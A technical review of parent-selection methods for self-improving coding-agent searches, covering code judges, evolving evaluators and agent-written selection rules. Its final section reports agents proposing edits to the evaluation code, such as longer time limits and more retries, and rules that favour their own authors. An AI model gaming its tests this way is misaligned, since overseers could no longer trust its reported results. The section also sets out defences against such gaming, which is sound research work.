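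## Other guides: code judges, changing evaluators and rules written by the agents

SICA, DGM and HGM have no information about a new agent until test results come in, and the first few results are mostly noise. SIFT, built by Fu and colleagues, supplements test results with a language model that reads the code of two agents and predicts which will perform better. Other systems change the evaluator during the search or let the agents rewrite the selection rule.

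### A judge that reads the code

Once a child has passed SIFT's four easy tasks, the judge compares it with up to ten agents that already rank high in the archive. The judge sees the source files that differ between the two agents, but no benchmark tasks or test results. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, each comparison costs about $0.044, so ten cost about $0.44. Testing the child on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

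Raw win counts would be misleading, because some agents face stronger opponents than others. SIFT therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired contests into a ranking. The model gives each agent i a strength θ_i such that

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75 percent of comparisons. SIFT computes the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses so far. An unbeaten agent would get an infinite strength, so SIFT first gives both agents in every pair a few imaginary wins against each other.

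It then samples parents with the probability

P(i) ∝ exp(−α × r_b − β × r_a − η × log(1 + v))

where r_b is the agent's rank by judge strength, r_a is its rank by benchmark accuracy, and v is how often SIFT has already chosen it as a parent. The best agent has rank 0. Fu and colleagues set α, β and η to 1, which simplifies the weight to exp(−r_b − r_a)/(1 + v). The last factor looks like DGM's discount for children, but v goes up as soon as a modification starts, so it includes failed attempts and those still running. DGM counts neither.

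For an untested child, the search uses the parent's accuracy but the child's own judge rank. The search can therefore tell two untested siblings apart, which HGM cannot do. In the following example, C is an untested child of B.

| Agent | Judge rank | Accuracy rank | Times chosen | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 13% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 68% |
| C (untested) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 18% |
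| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% |

C is a more likely parent than A, the top scorer, before it has attempted any of the 50 tasks.

Under this formula, an agent loses 63 percent of its weight for each place it drops in either ranking. An agent that leads both rankings has 7.4 times the weight of the runner-up in both, and SIFT has to choose the leader seven times before the runner-up becomes more likely. SIFT would have to choose the leader 54 times before an agent in third place in both rankings became more likely than the leader, and a typical run has only 30 modifications. Fu and colleagues prove that the rule returns to every agent infinitely often if the archive never changes, but that is little help in a run this short.

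Ranking also discards the size of differences. Neighbors in the accuracy ranking may differ by one task out of 50, and the formula treats that gap the same as a gap of 20 points. A one-task gap would barely change the output of DGM's sigmoid.

### How good the judge's rankings are

Fu and colleagues first checked the judge on 50 agents from a Polyglot search. (They report only 30 modifications for that search, so it is unclear how it produced 50 agents.) The rank correlation between the strengths the judge assigned to agents and their accuracy was 0.68 when it saw complete files, and 0.40 when it saw the original agent and the chain of edits. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the two correlations correspond to ordering about 75 and 64 percent of pairs correctly. Showing each pair in both orders, to cancel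 any order preference, roughly doubled the cost and changed the results little.

On Terminal-Bench, the agent that solved the most search tasks, 19, fell to 28.1 percent on the full benchmark. The judge's top choice from the same search solved 18 search tasks but averaged 36.7 percent over three full evaluations. The 8.6-point gap is about twice its standard error, so the judge's choice is probably the better agent.

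The judge had found faults in the top scorer that the score did not reveal. The agent's main addition, a routine for checking its own work, was off by default. Its rewritten command tool also opened a new shell on every call, although it was described as keeping the shell's state.

Fu and colleagues then tested the agents from that search on the full benchmark. Across 20 agents, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the results. In a second search with a weaker judge, GPT-5, the correlation was 0.71. Among its own top five agents, the stronger judge ordered every pair correctly, while GPT-5 ordered only half of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The best agent from the GPT-5 search averaged 34.5 percent, but GPT-5 had not ranked it first.

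These results support using the judge to pick the final agent more than using it to guide the search. The top scorer from the search without a judge averaged 29.2 percent, but the paper describes full evaluations of the whole archive only for the two searches with judges. The archive from the search without a judge may also have held a good agent that was missed because the search scores were noisy. Oddly, SIFT's printed algorithm returns the agent with the highest measured accuracy, which on Terminal-Bench would have been the one at 28.1 percent.

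On Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the tasks, the final agents had these scores on all 225 tasks:

| Judge | Polyglot score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.1% |

Each row is one search. Three repeats with GPT-5.4 all reached at least 32.0 percent, so the search without a judge scored lowest of the five. If the judge made no difference, it would still score lowest one time in five. The paper's Polyglot comparison with HGM is less useful, because HGM's score probably comes from a smaller set of tasks.

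SWE-bench allows a closer comparison with HGM, because Fu and colleagues used the same starting agent, the same models for coding and self-modification, and the same limit of 800 tests. They retested the top two agents from each search three times. Without the search scores, which helped to pick some of the agents, the judge's top two averaged 49.4 and 53.3 percent, and the two top scorers from a search without a judge averaged 42.2 and 51.1 percent. The judge's agents scored higher overall, but the judge ranked them in the wrong order. Both averaged less than the 56.7 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for HGM, though HGM's score may include some luck from the search.

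All of this concerns an agent's current performance. The judge is asked which candidate is more likely to improve performance, and Fu and colleagues check its answers against the candidates' own scores. They do not measure whether agents the judge ranks highly have better descendants. They give one example, in which the judge favored an agent with middling accuracy whose child then reached the highest accuracy in the run, 42 percent on the search tasks.

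A judge that predicts an agent's present performance helps if benchmark scores mislead mainly because they are noisy, but not if even an exact score predicts descendants poorly. It might make that second problem worse, since Fu and colleagues observed that their judge favors conservative changes over additional machinery. It would probably give a low rank to a large restructuring that improves descendants two generations later.

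The data to test this already exist. For every agent with children, a team could compare the agent's judge rank before its first expansion with its children's scores on fresh tasks, then repeat the comparison using the agent's accuracy instead of its rank.

### Clade scores when the evaluator changes

SIFT adds a judge to a benchmark, but some tasks have no benchmark. No test suite can measure whether a research paper is good, so a search for better paper-writing agents has to rely on a language model as the reviewer. A fixed reviewer soon stops being useful. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a search with a fixed reviewer ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers were all accepted, so the reviewer could no longer distinguish that writer from a better one.

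Their system therefore evolves the reviewers along with the writers. It takes its name from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each node in the tree is a workspace that holds task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The search chooses parents by Thompson sampling on clade results, as HGM does, and tests each agent in each of its roles in turn.

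Changing the evaluator would normally make a clade estimate misleading. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 40 of 50 papers from an old clade, and a strict reviewer then accepted 10 of 50. A newer clade submitted papers only to the strict reviewer, which accepted 15 of 50. The pooled rates are 50 percent for the old clade and 30 percent for the new one, although the strict reviewer accepted more of the new clade's papers.

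Iacob and colleagues avoid this by dividing the search into periods:

1. During a period, one evaluator stays frozen and grades every task agent, so a pass means the same thing throughout.
2. Meanwhile, the search tests challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the period, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if the 5th percentile of belief about its accuracy is higher.
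4. After a replacement, the system deletes every result that depended on the old evaluator and recalculates all clade totals. Results from ordinary tests stay.

(Their formula for the percentile contains the inverse function that is missing from the printed formula in the HGM paper, which supports the reading that HGM means a low percentile too.)

The periods between evaluator replacements double in length, so even if the system redid all earlier evaluator-dependent results at every replacement, the total would be at most twice the test budget. If the evaluator could be replaced after every test, the total would grow with the square of the budget. In practice, the system regrades an old agent only when the search returns to it, using saved outputs where possible.

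Deletion also affects clade sampling, because a clade that loses most of its results moves back toward the flat starting belief, which has a mean of 50 percent. If the new reviewer accepts only 30 percent of papers, clades it has not yet judged can look better than those it has. HGM overestimates new agents on a hard benchmark in the same way.

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a version of *Hyperagents* that uses HGM's search and a fixed evaluator:

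| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks (28 unseen) | 21 solved | 23 solved |
| Polyglot (166 unseen tasks) | 116 solved | 119 solved |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Mean proof grade, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

Chance could account for both coding results. On DeepSWE the standard error of the difference is around 11 points, and the lead is 7.

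The DeepSWE logs also cast doubt on the explanation that a better code reviewer guided the search. The six reviewers before the last each accepted at least 82 percent of the failing patches they judged and at least 89 percent of the passing ones. Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted 21 percent of failing patches and 35 percent of passing ones, but it took over only after the search had produced its best coder.

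Working on two roles at once may still have helped. In that run, 83 percent of the accepted edits that changed code affected both roles or code that the coder and reviewer shared. For example, the first edit in the winning lineage gave the reviewer access to the repository and the coder a checklist drawn from the task description. Iacob and colleagues did not run a version with a useless reviewer, so the benefit of working on both roles remains a guess.

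The paper-writing result is stronger. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system, but without it the acceptance rates are 25.7 percent for the fixed-evaluator run and 43.7 percent for the evolving system. At about the same search cost as the fixed-evaluator run, the evolving system already had a writer with a 42.0 percent acceptance rate from the other three reviewers. No human expert read the papers, so the experiment shows only that the writers became better at getting papers accepted by automated reviewers, including some that played no part in their evolution.

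For proofs, the same check removes the evolving system's advantage over a hand-built baseline. Its prover scores 4.33 against the baseline's 4.07 with all three graders, but 4.03 against 4.08 without the system's own grader.

Deleting old results changes which agents the search favors. When the system kept them, the rankings before and after a replacement stayed correlated at 0.90 or more, but with deletion the correlation settled well below that. The changed ranking may not be better, though. In an experiment on paper reviewing, the best reviewer reached 95.0 percent accuracy with deletion and 92.9 percent without, and both figures have a margin of error of more than 10 points.

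Both sides of the main comparison choose parents by clade, so it contains no evidence on whether the clade is a better guide than an agent's own results. It does show what the clade method needs in order to work at all: results that mean the same thing for every agent in the total. (The rule of testing agents by clade score, from *Who evaluates the evaluator*, appears only in the simplified code of that blog post by Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues. The full system uses each agent's own record.)

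### Letting agents write the selection rule

*Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) tested in a side experiment whether the agents could find a good rule for choosing parents themselves. The search began by choosing parents at random, and the agents could edit the code that made the choice. The experiment compared this with purely random choice and with the paper's handcrafted rule, the variant of DGM's formula with a moving midpoint. Each version ran five times on paper review and robot reward design. The starting agent averaged 0.030 on the test tasks.

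| Selection rule | Average test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Written by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handcrafted | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

The order is as expected, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Random choice achieves about four fifths of the handcrafted rule's gain over the starting agent. Keeping an archive seems to matter much more than how parents are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, the median test scores were 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on reward design, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the full system.

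Within a few iterations, the agents in all five runs replaced random choice with a form of the upper-confidence rule from Monte Carlo tree search:

score = normalized performance + c × √(ln(total children + 1)/(own children + 1))

The constant c has a large effect on how agents rank. Suppose the archive's agents have 50 children in total and c is 1. The bonus is 1.98 for a childless agent and 0.89 for one with four children. That gap is larger than the range of normalized performance, so the worst childless agent would rank above the best agent with four children. If c were 0.1, performance would outweigh the bonus.

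Later versions added random sampling with an adjustable temperature, bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and a check that raised c by 40 percent when all scores were close together. Zhang and colleagues suspect this complexity made the rules too sensitive.

The way the experiment adopted new rules may also have held it back. At each step, the most recent agent in the archive supplies the rule, even if that agent performs poorly. A child that breaks the selection code could therefore misdirect the next choice for the whole archive. A safer design would try each new rule for a fixed share of the budget and keep the old one as a fallback, but a rule's effect takes many modifications to show, so a run of 100 modifications allows few such trials.

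The agents took the remaining budget into account, which DGM's formula does not. Their instructions included the number of iterations left, and one agent wrote guidance that called for fundamental changes when more than five remained and for critical fixes and fine-tuning when two or fewer remained. This guidance affects what an agent changes but not which agent the system selects.

The team's imp@50 experiment, described earlier, directly measures an agent's ability to produce improvements, but each measurement takes 50 modifications, far too many for choosing a parent. The growth score needs little extra computation because it uses descendants that already exist, but it can fail to identify agents with this ability. Zhang and colleagues also used it to pick agents from runs of a customized DGM, and when these agents had to produce mathematics graders, their median gain after 50 modifications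 was zero. Having had successful descendants on one task did not make them good at producing improvements on another. In those runs a fixed, hand-written procedure proposed the changes, so part of the earlier success was probably due to the procedure.

*Organon* goes further by letting one persistent agent revise its whole search procedure during a run. The agent commits to a number of attempts, inspects the results, and then either continues unchanged or rewrites its selection rule, diagnostic tools, memory or instructions to its workers. Revisions do not erase the history of attempts, and the agent can undo a change that does not help. The agent selects candidate programs, not agents that modify themselves.

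The revisions to parent selection described earlier (sharper weights for close scores, a count of unfinished attempts and the end of a novelty bonus) were all based on patterns in a run's records. Each fixes a known weakness of DGM-style formulas, and a person reading the same logs could have made it. The advantage is that the correction happens during the run. The risk is overreacting to a handful of attempts, since a lineage without recent gains may just have been unlucky.

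On each of ten programming-contest problems, *Organon* beat every competing search framework, and its average score was 20.5 percent higher than that of EvoX, which also adapts its selection strategy. This is weak evidence about parent selection alone, because the agent can change so much else. *Organon* also argues against having a model choose each branch case by case, without an explicit rule. Its example is SwarmResearch, where a central model that allocated work to branches stayed close to greedy even when given instructions meant to prevent this.

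Tuning a rule on old searches takes less compute than running new ones. According to *Organon*, Dream-RSI, a 2026 system, does this by replaying recorded search trees to refine its exploration policy while the agent doing the search stays fixed. The results are already on file, so a team could try hundreds of settings with the compute needed for one real run.

But a recorded tree contains results only for the parents that the original rule chose. If B has two children on record, there is no result for a new rule that selects B a third time. Replay therefore works best for rules that resemble the old one and worst for a rule that would return to neglected agents, the case most relevant to the mismatch between scores and descendants. Recording some searches with random parent choice would cover more of these cases. In the *Hyperagents* experiment, random choice was not much worse than the alternatives,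 so recording such searches might not reduce performance much.

### Lineages that loosen the test

All of these rules favor agents with good results, which an agent can also get by making its test easier. In the Polyglot searches, the model that diagnoses failures occasionally proposed changes to the evaluation program, such as longer time limits or more retries. Fu and colleagues blocked these changes by restricting which files an agent could write to and rejecting any patch that touched the evaluation code. No such patch entered their final experiments.

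If such a change had got through, the archive would have spread it, because children inherit their parent's code and every descendant would have had the easier test too. Suppose a longer time limit raises an agent's pass rate from 50 to 60 percent without making it any better at coding. DGM's formula would then increase the agent's weight by 46 percent.

The clade estimate makes the problem worse because pooling results reduces noise but leaves a shared bias in place, so the search favors the wrong clade more often as it collects more data. For example, one clade might keep the original time limit and pass 50 percent of its tests, while another has a longer limit and passes 60 percent. The second clade's random draw is higher about 86 percent of the time with 60 tests each, and about 99 percent of the time with 240 tests each. The inflated results also count for all the ancestors of the agent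 that made the change, so the search may return to them too.

A code judge could detect such a change because it reads the files. But if it is instructed only to predict which agent will perform better, a longer time limit counts in the agent's favor. It would need a separate instruction to check whether an agent has altered the test conditions.

With a learned evaluator, an agent can exploit the test without touching any protected file. The reviewer that evolved in Iacob and colleagues' fixed-evaluator run accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, the Red Queen system collects the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of human-written test papers and about 30 percent of papers by the evolved writers. Its accuracy on the human papers was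 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the lenient reviewer. Because the method treats every collected paper as bad, it would also penalize a reviewer for recognizing a good AI-written paper.

The fixed examples with known answers cannot reveal weaknesses they do not cover, but they keep such evaluators from drifting as long as no agent can edit them. An agent that writes its own selection rule needs a similar restriction. A bonus for recent agents, like the one in *Hyperagents*, also favors the agent that wrote the rule and its latest relatives, whatever the reason for adding it.

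The boundary between the agent and its test is partly a design choice. SIFT rejects changes to time limits in the evaluation code. The Red Queen system lets its agents change several of their own time limits and the number of tool calls per task, but enforces separate caps on time and money that they cannot edit. In its Polyglot run, the first change in the lineage of one of the best coders raised the limit on tool calls from 16 to 40. The rules allowed this, and it may well have helped solve more tasks, but a selection rule that counts only passes will favor lineages that spend more per task. SICA's utility also rewards speed and low cost, so such spending counts against an agent.

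Before trusting a lineage that has suddenly pulled ahead, a team can rerun the lineage's best agent with the original evaluation code, time limits and retry counts. If the lead disappears, removing that agent alone is not enough, because its descendants carry the same change and its results count toward the totals of all its ancestors. The team could follow the Red Queen system, which records the evaluator that produced each result and so can delete the affected results and recalculate every clade from the rest.
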